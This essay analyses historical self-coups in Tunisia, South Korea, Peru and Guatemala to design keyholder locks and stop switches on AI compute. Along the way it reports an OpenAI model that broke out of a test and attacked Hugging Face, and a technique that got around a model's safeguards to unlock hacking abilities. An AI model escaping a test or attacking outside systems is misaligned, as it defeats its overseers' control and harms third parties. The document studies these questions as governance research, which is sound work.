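Tunisia's President Kais Saied began his self-coup on 25 July 2021. According to Chin and Wright, he dismissed parliament and the judiciary to make the presidency more powerful. He was still in power more than three years later.

Tunisia's army physically shut the parliament. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* notes that the US State Department nevertheless certified to Congress that the country's military remained an apolitical and professional force. An army can be apolitical and still help close a parliament, because apolitical armies tend to defer to civilians, but such an army protects a legislature only as long as the president wants it to. The same article recommends that American training programmes teach foreign officers what to do when a president gives them quasi-legal but undemocratic orders.

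Tunisia's president moved against both legislators and judges, and the judges fared no better than the legislators. One reason to divide keys between the two groups is that if a president overpowers one, the other can still refuse. That works if he attacks only one of them, so in Tunisia the two groups' keys would not have been independent protections.

### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Yoon began preparing well before the night he declared martial law. Around October 2024, drones flew covertly to Pyongyang on his orders. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, and the Seoul High Court upheld his conviction on 4 December 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Under a compute lock, he could also have saved up licences in the two months between the flights and the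 declaration.

The cabinet was the first body that could have stopped Yoon, but the ministers' presence helped him more than it restrained him. He called 11 members to his office shortly before he went on television. Several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that Yoon had told them what he had already decided, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He left out nine other members or told them too late to attend. Courts have since convicted Han too. An appeals court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, and its judges said he had lent the declaration procedural legitimacy, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM’s sentence to 15 years* (2026).

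Yoon declared martial law at 10:29 pm on 3 December. According to *South Korea*, an activist account published by Links, he formed a military command and sent armed special forces to occupy parliament and arrest leading politicians. Parliamentary officials and opposition party staff fought the soldiers inside the building, while activists and trade unionists gathered outside. Links is openly partisan, but a court also ruled in February 2026 that the deployment was an attempt to paralyse parliament and arrest key politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

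Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police. By 1:02 am, 153 minutes after the declaration, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had voted to end martial law, with none against. The cabinet then lifted it. The Korea Times reports that the vote came six hours after the declaration, which conflicts with the other accounts. Six hours is more likely the time from the declaration to the cabinet's decision.

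South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it, so 151 votes were enough. If soldiers and police had kept out 40 more of the lawmakers who voted, the Assembly would not have had enough votes.

Chin and Wright stress that party leaders united against Yoon and that, very unusually, he had launched his attempt without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. But his party's votes were not needed that night. Its 108 members supplied 18 of the 190 votes, and the other 172 would have been enough. Its defectors mattered more in the impeachment that followed, which needed 200 votes. Only 192 members belonged to other parties, so at least eight members of Yoon's party had to vote for it. The first motion failed, but the Assembly impeached him in a later vote that month.

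### Why the soldiers held back

An analysis of the attempt published by ArcaMax reports that troops were reluctant to attack the crowds outside the Assembly, and links the public's response to memories of the struggle that ended authoritarian rule in 1987. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* adds that no president had declared martial law since 1979, and that Koreans remember it as an autocrat's tool. Conscripts and young officers in Seoul would have grown up with that view of martial law.

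South Korea has also had successful self-coups. Chin and Wright list Park Chung-hee's in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan's in 1980, both from its decades of military rule. That fits their argument that long experience of democracy makes a self-coup harder, but we can't tell from one country whether the difference came from memory of that history, poor planning, or crowds who would have had to be hurt to get to the chamber.

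GIGA suggests that planning mattered a good deal, and that a less amateurish attempt might have allowed Yoon to set up an elected dictatorship. That seems right, given a margin of 39 votes. If troops had surrounded the building before the broadcast, as Peru's army surrounded Congress with tanks, they might have kept enough lawmakers out without having to attack a crowd.

The senior ranks showed less reluctance. Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was still defending the declaration at his last appeal hearing in November 2026. At the same hearing, Cho Ji-ho, who led the national police that night, said he regretted not opposing the orders, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that a Seoul court acquitted two former generals in October because prosecutors had not shown that the generals meant to undermine the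 constitutional order. Some officers may have taken part without deciding to overthrow anything, and they would be poor judges of when to refuse.

If the reluctance was mostly among the troops facing the crowd, replacing them with obedient machines would have removed most of it. A robot built to follow the president's orders would not have hesitated because of memories of 1987, and it could have blocked the doors of the National Assembly.

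### Yoon's removal and trials

Weeks after the National Assembly impeached him, Yoon used the presidential security service, which still followed his orders, to resist officers who came to arrest him. Prosecutors indicted him in January 2025, while he was in detention, making him the first sitting South Korean president to face arrest and indictment.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. It found that his decree had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. The ruling came too late to affect events on the night of the declaration, but it settled who held the presidency. Yoon's liberal rival, Lee Jae Myung, won the early election that followed.

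Chin and Wright had predicted this. In their data, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic is the only leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup. After the flawed 1994 election, he had to agree to hold a new one in 1996 and not run in it.

South Korean courts have dealt with Yoon's conduct in several separate cases. Three of them stood as follows in early December 2026.

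| Charges | Latest sentence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, from the Seoul Central District Court in February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, upheld by the Supreme Court in July 2026 | Final |
| Sending drones to Pyongyang to create a pretext | 23 years, from the Seoul High Court on 4 December 2026 | Reduced from 30 years on appeal |

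South Korean law allows only death or life imprisonment for the leader of an insurrection, and the special counsel has asked the appeals court to sentence Yoon to death (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The trial judges thought Yoon had meant to paralyse the National Assembly (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). Yoon maintains that his declaration of martial law was within his constitutional powers and was meant to alert the public to an opposition that was obstructing the government.

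### How long a lock would have had to hold

The attempts varied greatly in length, which affects what kind of lock would have been useful. Suppose AI compute had been under a consent lock with 24-hour licences, and Yoon had acted at a random moment between renewals. The chance of a licence expiring before the Assembly voted would have been about 11% (153 minutes out of 1,440), rising to 25% over the roughly six hours that martial law lasted. If he had acted just after a renewal, both chances would have been zero.

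A stop switch would have suited South Korea better. Enough legislators were free to vote within three hours, so if they had held the keys, they could presumably have ordered a halt as quickly, provided the order could reach the chips.

In slower crises, a licence can expire before the crisis ends. Guatemala's president attempted a self-coup in 1993, and the crisis lasted from 25 May to 5 June. A 24-hour licence would have expired early in the crisis, but a 30-day licence would have had only about a 37% chance of expiring during those 11 days. In Peru and Tunisia the presidents stayed in power for years, so even a three-month licence would have expired. The harder problem there would have been stopping the president from taking the keys and renewing the licence himself.

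The South Korean and Peruvian cases therefore support different designs, which is a reason to combine a stop order with a licence that expires. Whether this worked would still depend on who was free to use a key and whose instructions soldiers and officials followed.

| | Who could meet | Who could decide | Whose decision was obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru, April 1992** | Lawmakers could not enter Congress, which tanks had surrounded | Fujimori ruled by decree, with the constitution suspended | The army enforced Fujimori's closure of Congress |
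| **Tunisia, from July 2021** | The army had shut the parliament | Saied, who had dismissed parliament and the judiciary | The army enforced Saied's closure of parliament |
| **South Korea, December 2024** | 190 of 300 lawmakers, after they got past soldiers and police | The Assembly that night, and the Constitutional Court four months later | The cabinet followed the Assembly's vote, and the Court's ruling ended Yoon's presidency |

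## How could keyholders tell a self-coup from a lawful use of executive power?

Keyholders could learn more from how the president treats the people who could overrule him than from his legal justification, because leaders who carry out self-coups usually have one. While the legislature can still meet, a keyholder can probably wait a day safely before refusing to sign, but once soldiers are turning legislators away, waiting helps the president.

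That sign doesn't help against a president who obtains the keys lawfully, by choosing who holds them. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made this much easier in the United States. That same month, the US government showed how quickly it could take an AI model off the market.

### Emergency powers as legal cover

Kais Saied and Yoon Suk Yeol each relied on an article of his country's constitution. Article 80 of Tunisia's 2014 constitution let the president take any measures that exceptional circumstances required if an imminent danger threatened the nation's institutions, security or independence and disrupted the normal working of the state. Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency if troops are needed to keep public order.

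A keyholder would struggle to judge whether such a danger exists. In July 2021, Tunisia was in a deadly wave of Covid-19 and people were protesting in the streets, so someone could honestly have thought that the state had stopped working. A president can also claim to have seen intelligence that the keyholders have not. Keyholders could check the limits on the president's powers much more easily.

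| | Tunisia, Article 80 | South Korea, Article 77 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the president must tell** | He consults the head of government and the speaker, and informs the head of the Constitutional Court | He notifies the National Assembly without delay |
| **The legislature's position** | It stays in continuous session, and he may not dissolve it | It can vote to end martial law |
| **How others can end the emergency** | After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members can ask the Constitutional Court to rule within 15 days | A majority of all members can require him to lift martial law |
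| **What the president did** | Saied suspended the Assembly, and the army shut the building | Yoon sent troops to the Assembly, and his martial law command banned its activities |

Tunisia's constitution required the Assembly to stay in continuous session during the emergency, so Saied could not lawfully suspend it for 30 days, even if suspending it differed from dissolving it. In South Korea, the ban on the Assembly's activities came within about an hour of Yoon's broadcast. Article 77 of the constitution allows special measures affecting the powers of the executive and the courts, but not those of the legislature. In both countries, a keyholder could have found the breach that night by reading the constitution, without deciding whether the emergency was real.

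An official ruling would have taken much longer. Tunisia had no Constitutional Court, because its politicians had never agreed on the judges. Even with one, legislators would have had to wait 30 days before asking for a ruling, and the judges could have taken another 15. Keyholders renewing a licence daily would have had to make about 45 decisions by then. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon.

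Fujimori's self-coup in Peru was easy to recognize because he openly suspended the constitution. A future leader who had studied Yoon's failure could be more careful, leaving the legislature open, banning nothing, and detaining forty opposition members on criminal charges before a vote. Each arrest would come with a warrant, so the keyholders would have to decide whether the charges were genuine.

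### What could trigger a refusal

Keyholders could agree in advance on an event that would make them stop signing. For example, they could refuse to sign if the president declares an emergency and the legislature has not met within, say, 24 hours. They could also wait for a court to rule against the president, or each use their own judgement.

| Trigger | When it would stop the compute wrongly | When it would miss a self-coup |
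|---|---|---|
| The legislature fails to meet | An earthquake or a missile attack keeps members away, or one party stays away to deny a quorum | The president lets his allies in and keeps his opponents out |
| A court rules against the president | Judges overreach, and a higher court later reverses them | The judges are in detention, loyal to the president or still writing the ruling |
| Each holder decides | Holders dislike the president, or believe a forged broadcast | Holders are frightened, sympathetic or unsure |

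A missed legislative sitting would have been a good trigger in Peru and Tunisia, where soldiers kept legislators out of the building. It would not have worked in South Korea, where the Assembly met within three hours. The Assembly's vote against martial law would have been the obvious signal there.

Engineers could not fully automate either trigger. A chip cannot detect whether a parliament met, so someone, perhaps the clerk, would have to sign a statement that it did. The clerk would then effectively be a keyholder, and the president's allies could coerce him or her.

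Court rulings should cause the fewest false alarms, but they may not come quickly. El Salvador's supreme court ruled against President Bukele the day after he took soldiers into the legislature in 2020, so a daily licence would have come up for renewal at most once before the ruling. Keyholders who waited for the ruling on South Korea's President Yoon would have kept signing licences for months.

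Individual judgement is faster, and how often it goes wrong depends heavily on how many refusals it takes to stop the compute. Suppose there are seven keyholders, each with a 10% chance of mistaking a lawful emergency for a self-coup and refusing, and a 60% chance of recognising a real self-coup and refusing. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently.

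| Refusals needed to stop the compute | Chance of stopping it in a lawful emergency | Chance of stopping it in a self-coup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 90% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 71% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 42% |

The rarity of self-coups weakens the case for requiring only three refusals. If a country has 20 lawful emergencies for every attempted self-coup, a three-refusal lock will wrongly stop about one lawful use of power for every two attempts, and 36% of all its stoppages will be mistakes. Requiring four refusals cuts that share to about 7%, but the lock will then miss 29% of self-coups. The true figures would probably be worse, since seven people watching the same broadcast are likely to make the same mistake.

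Under a consent lock with a short renewal interval, holders can correct many of these mistakes. If they wrongly refuse on Monday night, they can sign on Tuesday morning after the country has lost some hours of compute, and if they wrongly sign, they can refuse the next day. A short interval therefore makes misjudging the executive less harmful, and it also limits how long an executive can keep using the compute after a refusal. The exception is a wrong refusal during a real attack on the country, when losing the compute for one night could be a disaster.

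### Keys that a president can obtain lawfully

Regulators know the industry, but a president who can dismiss them can take their keys.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The law had required a cause, such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such protections. Dozens of agencies have similar rules, and the president can probably now dismiss their members at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

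Job protection for members of a new commission with a key to AI compute would probably not survive either. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a licence to a private data centre seems to fit that description. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a commission founded in 2027 would lack. The dissenting justices asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception, and the answer may matter a lot to anyone designing an independent keyholder.

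The president could also have taken the keys before the Court ruled. Lower courts had ordered that Rebecca Slaughter and Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, be reinstated, but the Supreme Court paused those orders during the litigation. A keyholder in their position could have won in the lower courts and still had no key when a self-coup began.

One option Congress still has, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to require a quorum, so that an agency can't act with too few members present. If an AI commission needed a quorum to sign with its key, a president who dismissed most of its members would make the key unusable but wouldn't gain control of it, at least until replacements took office.

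The other option is to require a supermajority, so that an agency could act only if at least one minority-party member agreed. For a lock, the law would have to base the supermajority on all the commission's seats, including vacant ones. If it counted only the members still in office, the president could dismiss the minority members and let the rest vote unanimously.

Congress might also put a key in an agency of its own. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as accepting that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. But stopping a private company's chips may not count as one of those functions. A badly designed system would also be hard to repair later. Justice Gorsuch expects presidents to veto attempts to reduce their regulatory power, so Congress might need enough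 votes to override them.

Even where keyholders have secure terms, a president can get the keys by waiting for those terms to expire. Suppose seven holders serve staggered seven-year terms, one key falls vacant each year, and the president fills every vacancy with an ally. After three years he can block everyone else's renewals under a five-of-seven lock, and after five he can run the compute without anyone else's approval. Soldiers would never surround the legislature, and each appointment would look ordinary on its own. A trigger based on the legislature missing a sitting would not detect this kind of takeover. Peru's Congress was open when Fujimori's allies there passed the law that let him run for a third term.

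One partial remedy is to treat any change of keyholder as a warning. The lock could reject a new holder's signature for six months, or until most of the other holders had accepted the newcomer. Replacing three holders at once would then halt the compute. But the rule could also halt it after an ordinary change of government, when several officials may leave on the same day, and it does little against a president who replaces one holder a year.

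### Who could switch off AI in 2026

In June 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a letter from the US government led the company to withdraw two of the world's strongest AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and did not give specific details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, which Fortune (2026) reports it did late that day.

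The letter was the type the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis.

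The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

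Who kept access matters most for a self-coup. Robert Wright, in his newsletter Nonzero, points out that the administration could still use Mythos while the public had neither model. He sees no evidence that the administration used Mythos to gain power at home. Still, the order stopped nearly everyone except the government that issued it, but a lock against a self-coup has to stop the government too.

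Companies soon began to comply without an order like this one. Wright reports that OpenAI accepted a delay to its GPT-5.6 model without protest. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that developers go along with such requests, even though no law requires it, partly because they fear the administration would otherwise do something worse. A president with this much influence would keep it even if engineers installed a lock. The lock might stop him from running his own AI, but he could still cut off his opponents' access to theirs.

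Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. According to *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, the minister could have ordered the shutdown of whole data centres or of AI systems inside them. TechRound reports that 11 MPs backed the plan, and that operators would have had notice where possible and a right to challenge an order in the High Court. Operators would also have needed technical systems for carrying out a shutdown, which would have been useful for building a stop switch with several holders.

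*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords made a similar call in September. Ministers turned down the power. According to the BBC's account, relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), they reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or build it. That objection is about whether the switch would work, and it would apply equally if judges held the switch.

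In October the government proposed a clause of its own. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what seems to be the same clause more mildly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

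Anthropic's chief executive wants the American government to have more power than it used in June, but with clearer rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law on frontier AI that would require testing and let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his condition, a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

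Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a licence to train. He adds that Amodei would have a qualified agency block models whose capabilities exceeded their safeguards. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss that agency's leaders at will. A well-defined process would make it harder to act on a whim, since a company could sue the agency for ignoring its own rules, but the president could still take any key the agency held.

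In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He suggested that judges or a legal review panel might control an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. They could in principle hold a similar switch for data centres.

### The case for leaving the switch with the executive

The executive can act quickly. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of the Commerce Department's order, while Amodei expects Congress could take several years to pass a law. Some emergencies will also be real. Leicht mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wright worries about presidential abuse but argued that suspending Fable might have been right, because criminals who got past its safeguards could use it to design a biological weapon. If five people have to agree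 before anyone can stop a model like that, they may act too late.

A president also has an electoral mandate, which a panel of keyholders would lack. In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that officials must be removable to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Voters who dislike how a president uses the switch can elect another, but they would find it harder to remove a judge or a foreign official who had shut down the country's data centres by mistake.

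Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* defends divided control but concedes that spreading authority beyond the executive can slow down good policy as well as bad. It argues that a law should still work when the people in power are hostile to it, and that a law that depends on a cooperative executive will fail when it is most needed.

That answer is strongest for self-coups, because the argument from accountability assumes that the president will face the voters again, and a president who has closed the legislature may not intend to. Wright describes the danger as a president who uses the most powerful AI for repression while keeping it from everyone who might resist. If one office holds the only switch, nobody else can shut off the compute that office is using.

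The arguments from speed and emergencies justify letting a president stop AI, but they don't require that he alone decide who may run it. A law could let the president order an immediate halt that lapsed after 14 days unless a court or the legislature confirmed it. The Fable order, which lasted 18 days, would have needed confirmation once. The law could also apply the halt to the government's own copies of a model, so that a president could not keep using it while stopping everyone else. But during a cyberattack the government might need that model to defend itself, and any exception for defence could be abused.

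A deadline can also stop the executive from blocking a decision by doing nothing. Asterisk cites a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which would let them go straight to a federal court if the Labor Department hasn't ruled on their complaint within 180 days. The same principle applies to a compute lock, though the deadline would need to be hours.

Leicht proposes dividing authority over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators. Dividing it between agencies would add little protection against a self-coup, because the president commands both. Congress and outside evaluators would be harder for him to control. But Leicht doesn't expect even these measures to withstand a government determined to override them, which is what keyholders would face during a self-coup.

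## Can legislators or judges hold keys against an executive who suspends them?

Legislators and judges suspended by an executive can still use their keys, but only if the keys are assigned to named people rather than to posts, and the holders can sign without gathering in one building. They could then deny the executive AI compute, but they couldn't use the keys to reopen a parliament or make soldiers obey a court. In the United States, giving keys to members of Congress would face a legal obstacle even before a coup, because the Supreme Court has struck down several schemes that gave them a veto over executive action.

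### Three ways to give a legislature a key

A locked chip checks signatures against a list of approved keys. A decree that dissolves parliament does not change that list, so the decree's effect depends on who can use the keys afterwards and who can add new ones.

The simplest design gives the legislature one key, and an officer such as the speaker signs with it after the chamber votes. Alternatively, each seat could have an office-bound key, which passes to whoever next fills the seat, or each member could have a personal key and keep it whatever happens to the seat. A court could use any of these designs too.

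| What the executive does | One key for the institution | Office-bound keys | Personal keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dissolves the chamber** | Nobody can use the key until a new chamber meets | Nobody holds the keys until new members take their seats | Former members can still sign |
| **Arrests some members** | The key works if the rest can form a quorum and the speaker is free | The detainees cannot sign, but the others can | The detainees cannot sign, but the others can |
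| **Fills the seats with allies** | The new majority controls the key | Each ally brings the executive another key | The allies get no keys |

Under a consent lock, dissolving the legislature or courts and arresting their members gains the executive little, because it only stops keyholders from consenting. He gets the compute by replacing them with people who will consent. When President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup on 25 May 1993, his decree removed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court and let him name their successors alone, according to Larios Hernández, in *Symposium*. If those judges had held keys that moved automatically with their seats, he could have transferred all the keys to his own appointees by decree.

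Designers could make the transfer harder by requiring the outgoing holder, or most of the other keyholders, to sign the transfer before a seat's key passes to a successor. Serrano would then have needed help from the judges he had just dismissed. But a legislator who lost an ordinary election could also refuse to hand over the key. Someone would have to settle such disputes, perhaps an electoral commission, whose members the executive might appoint.

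Personal keys avoid the transfer problem, but a member who loses an election could keep blocking the country's compute for life without a mandate. Each key therefore needs an expiry date, which should be set when the member takes office so that no later decree can bring it forward.

Suppose legislators serve four-year terms and their keys expire three months after the scheduled end of the term. If the president closes the chamber in the sixth month, they can withhold their signatures for another 45 months. If he waits until the 47th month, they can do so for only four. After that, the old keys have expired and no lawful election has produced new keyholders. A consent lock that required legislators' signatures would stay shut, keeping out the executive but also any government that later restored the constitution. That government would need a recovery procedure, which the executive would try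 to use first.

A personal key also gives the executive more reason to threaten its holder. He can get an office-bound key by dismissing the officeholder, but to get a personal key he needs the holder's cooperation, or their device and passphrase.

### Why 300 keyholders can fail together

South Korea's National Assembly looks very reliable if its members act independently. It needed 151 of its 300 members to end martial law in December 2024, and 190 voted. If each member independently had a 63% chance of arriving, the expected turnout would be about 190, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.63 × 0.37), or 8.4 members. A turnout below 151 would be about 4.7 standard deviations below that, which would happen once or twice in a million attempts.

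The members did not arrive independently. Only 18 of the 108 members of the president's party voted (17%), compared with 172 of the other 192 (90%). If each member had an equal and independent chance of arriving, about 68 members of his party would have been there.

Many lawmakers missed the vote for shared reasons. The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote* reports that soldiers and police blocked most of the 110 absentees, while some members were in their constituencies and couldn't get back in time. Prosecutors also accused the ruling party's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, of changing the venue of an emergency party meeting three times to keep lawmakers from voting. According to The Korea Times' *Daegu mayor acquitted of obstructing martial law vote* (2026), a Seoul court acquitted him in November because it found too little evidence that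 Yoon had asked Choo to block the vote or that Choo had agreed. Even if Choo changed the venue innocently, one person could have determined where dozens of keyholders went that night by messaging them.

Even a small correlation between members' arrivals would make the one-in-a-million estimate far too low. If the correlation between any two members were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √(1 + 299 × 0.1), to about 46 members, and the Assembly would fall short about one time in five.

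A sealed building is the extreme case. If soldiers have a 20% chance of closing the Assembly before it can act, it fails at least 20% of the time, whether it has 300 members or 3,000. Suppose instead that seven keyholders are in seven different places, any four of them can order a halt, and soldiers have an independent 20% chance of reaching each one first. The soldiers must reach at least four to prevent the halt, and they have only a 3.3% chance of doing so.

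Seven scattered people can be more dependable than 300 in one hall, but not against a well-prepared executive. If his soldiers had a 60% chance of reaching each place, they would reach at least four of the seven people 71% of the time, so the single hall would be slightly safer.

Raising the number of votes needed for a halt can let one party prevent it by staying away. JURIST's *South Korea president survives impeachment attempt in National Assembly* (2024) reports that the Assembly could not impeach Yoon on 7 December 2024, three days after martial law ended, because only 195 members attended and the motion needed 200. If a stop switch required the votes of two-thirds of all members, the president's party could protect him with just over a third of the seats.

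In May 2026 the same party defeated a constitutional amendment on martial law by boycotting the vote. Only 178 members attended, and the vote needed 191 (Son 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*).

The amendment would have changed the Assembly's power from something like a stop switch to something like a consent lock. At present, martial law continues until the Assembly demands its end. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* explains that under the draft, martial law would have lapsed if members voted it down or failed to approve it within 48 hours. Soldiers who sealed the building would then have blocked the approval the president needed. A general could still have ignored the lapse, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops working when the licence expires.

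The same default would help with compute, but 151 legislators can't reasonably sign a renewal every day, through holidays and election campaigns, so they would probably leave the job to a committee of about a dozen. The committee would be much easier to find and arrest than a whole parliament, and if its keys were office-bound, a friendly majority could replace its members in an afternoon.

### Signing from outside the building

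In July 2025, South Korea barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). An officer ordered to enter without that approval should now find it easier to recognise the order as illegal, but if he obeys it anyway, the members are still shut out of the building.

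Remote signing addresses the problem directly, and legislatures have some experience of it from the pandemic. In 2020, South Korean law allowed members to meet only in the Assembly. Park's *National Assembly Secretariat to Promote Bill for Remote Voting* described a plan to let members vote from home or the office on dedicated, certified devices. According to The Asia Business Daily's *The 21st National Assembly Changed by COVID-19*, the conservative opposition feared that the ruling party would dominate the Assembly even more once members no longer had to meet in person.

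The Asia Business Daily reported that the rule South Korea eventually adopted allowed remote sessions during serious epidemics and natural disasters, and was originally due to expire at the end of 2021. A committee report from Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, describes a proposal, lasting until the end of 2022, to allow remote voting during an exceptionally severe pandemic. Neither set of conditions would have covered a president sending troops to parliament.

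A lock could be more flexible than parliamentary procedure because it needs signatures, not a meeting. Each member could sign when ready, from anywhere with a connection, and the halt would take effect once enough had signed. With such a lock, members stuck behind police lines or far from Seoul in December 2024 could have taken part, and it would have been clearer which absentees wanted to vote.

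Remote signing has weaknesses. An executive can shut down the mobile network, which would block a stop order but also the renewals that a consent lock needs. If every member carries the same device, a single flaw in it could give the executive all the keys. Members are also easier to coerce when they sign at home, without the colleagues and cameras present in the chamber. Designers could add a duress code, a second passphrase that appears to sign but raises an alarm, though the executive would soon notice that the compute hadn't restarted.

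Members of Tunisia's suspended parliament met online in March 2022 and voted to end Saied's emergency measures, but he dissolved the parliament the same day. If they had personally held keys to a consent lock, their refusal to sign would have taken effect without his agreement, though it would not have restored the parliament.

### Who enforced the court's ruling in Guatemala

Guatemala's Constitutional Court is the best example of judges acting fast enough to matter. Serrano's decree dissolved Congress, gave him its legislative powers, suspended constitutional protections for individuals, and removed the attorney general and the ombudsman. The court declared the decree unconstitutional the day he issued it. According to Larios Hernández, the judges acted without anyone bringing a case because the constitution charged them with defending the constitutional order.

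The judges then needed someone to carry out the ruling. The court ordered the president to comply and the ministers of the interior and defence to help publish the ruling in the official newspaper. In the first days the army kept a low profile. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* (1993) cites an analyst who thought the army wanted this to look like a civilian coup, so that the public would welcome military rule if the coup failed.

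On 31 May the defence minister announced that Serrano had stepped down in accordance with the court's decision, and Congress chose a new president several days later. Larios Hernández credits the ruling's success to strong public opposition and the backing of the army and business. Foreign pressure also helped. As a legal adviser at the court, she has reason to stress its role, but even in her account the judges depended on the army.

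The court therefore decided in less than a day, but removing Serrano took six more days. If the court had held a key, so that a 24-hour compute licence required its approval, the judges could have refused to sign, and the compute would have stopped by 26 May without help from any minister. That alone would not have removed Serrano from the palace.

The strongest argument for giving judges a key is that they wouldn't need the executive to enforce their rulings, as courts usually do. But a court has few members, which makes it easier to disable. Guatemala's had five judges and five alternates, so detaining three judges could have prevented a majority unless alternates could replace them without the president's permission.

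An executive can also leave a court short of judges. South Korea's Constitutional Court had three vacant seats when it was considering Yoon's removal, and the parties were disputing whether the acting president could fill them, according to ABC News' *South Korea's acting leader vetoes opposition-sponsored bills, deepening political strife*. If each seat had carried a key, nobody could have used the keys for the vacant seats, and whoever appointed the new judges might have decided how the lock was used.

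Sitting judges may also face a conflict of interest, because they may later have to hear a lawsuit about their own refusal to sign. Retired judges with personal keys would not face that conflict, and a president could not dismiss them because they had already left office. But they would be deciding as private citizens, without a court's authority.

### When a legislature can meet freely

On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, and Congress removed him within hours. Members defied his order and met earlier than planned, according to ABS-CBN News' *Peru president ousted, arrested after bid to dissolve Congress*. Removing him required 87 of the 130 votes, and 101 members voted in favor, with six against and ten abstaining.

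By then the president had hardly anyone left to enforce the dissolution. AS/COA's *Primer* (2022) reports that ministers, diplomats and the head of the army had quickly resigned in protest. Security forces detained him shortly after the vote.

Members could easily have used a key to AI compute that day, but they would hardly have needed one. They would have needed it badly in 1992, when tanks surrounded the building. Legislators' keys seem most valuable in cases between these two, when soldiers turn up but hesitate, or when AI has replaced some of the people who would have resigned.

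### Why American legislators may not be allowed a key

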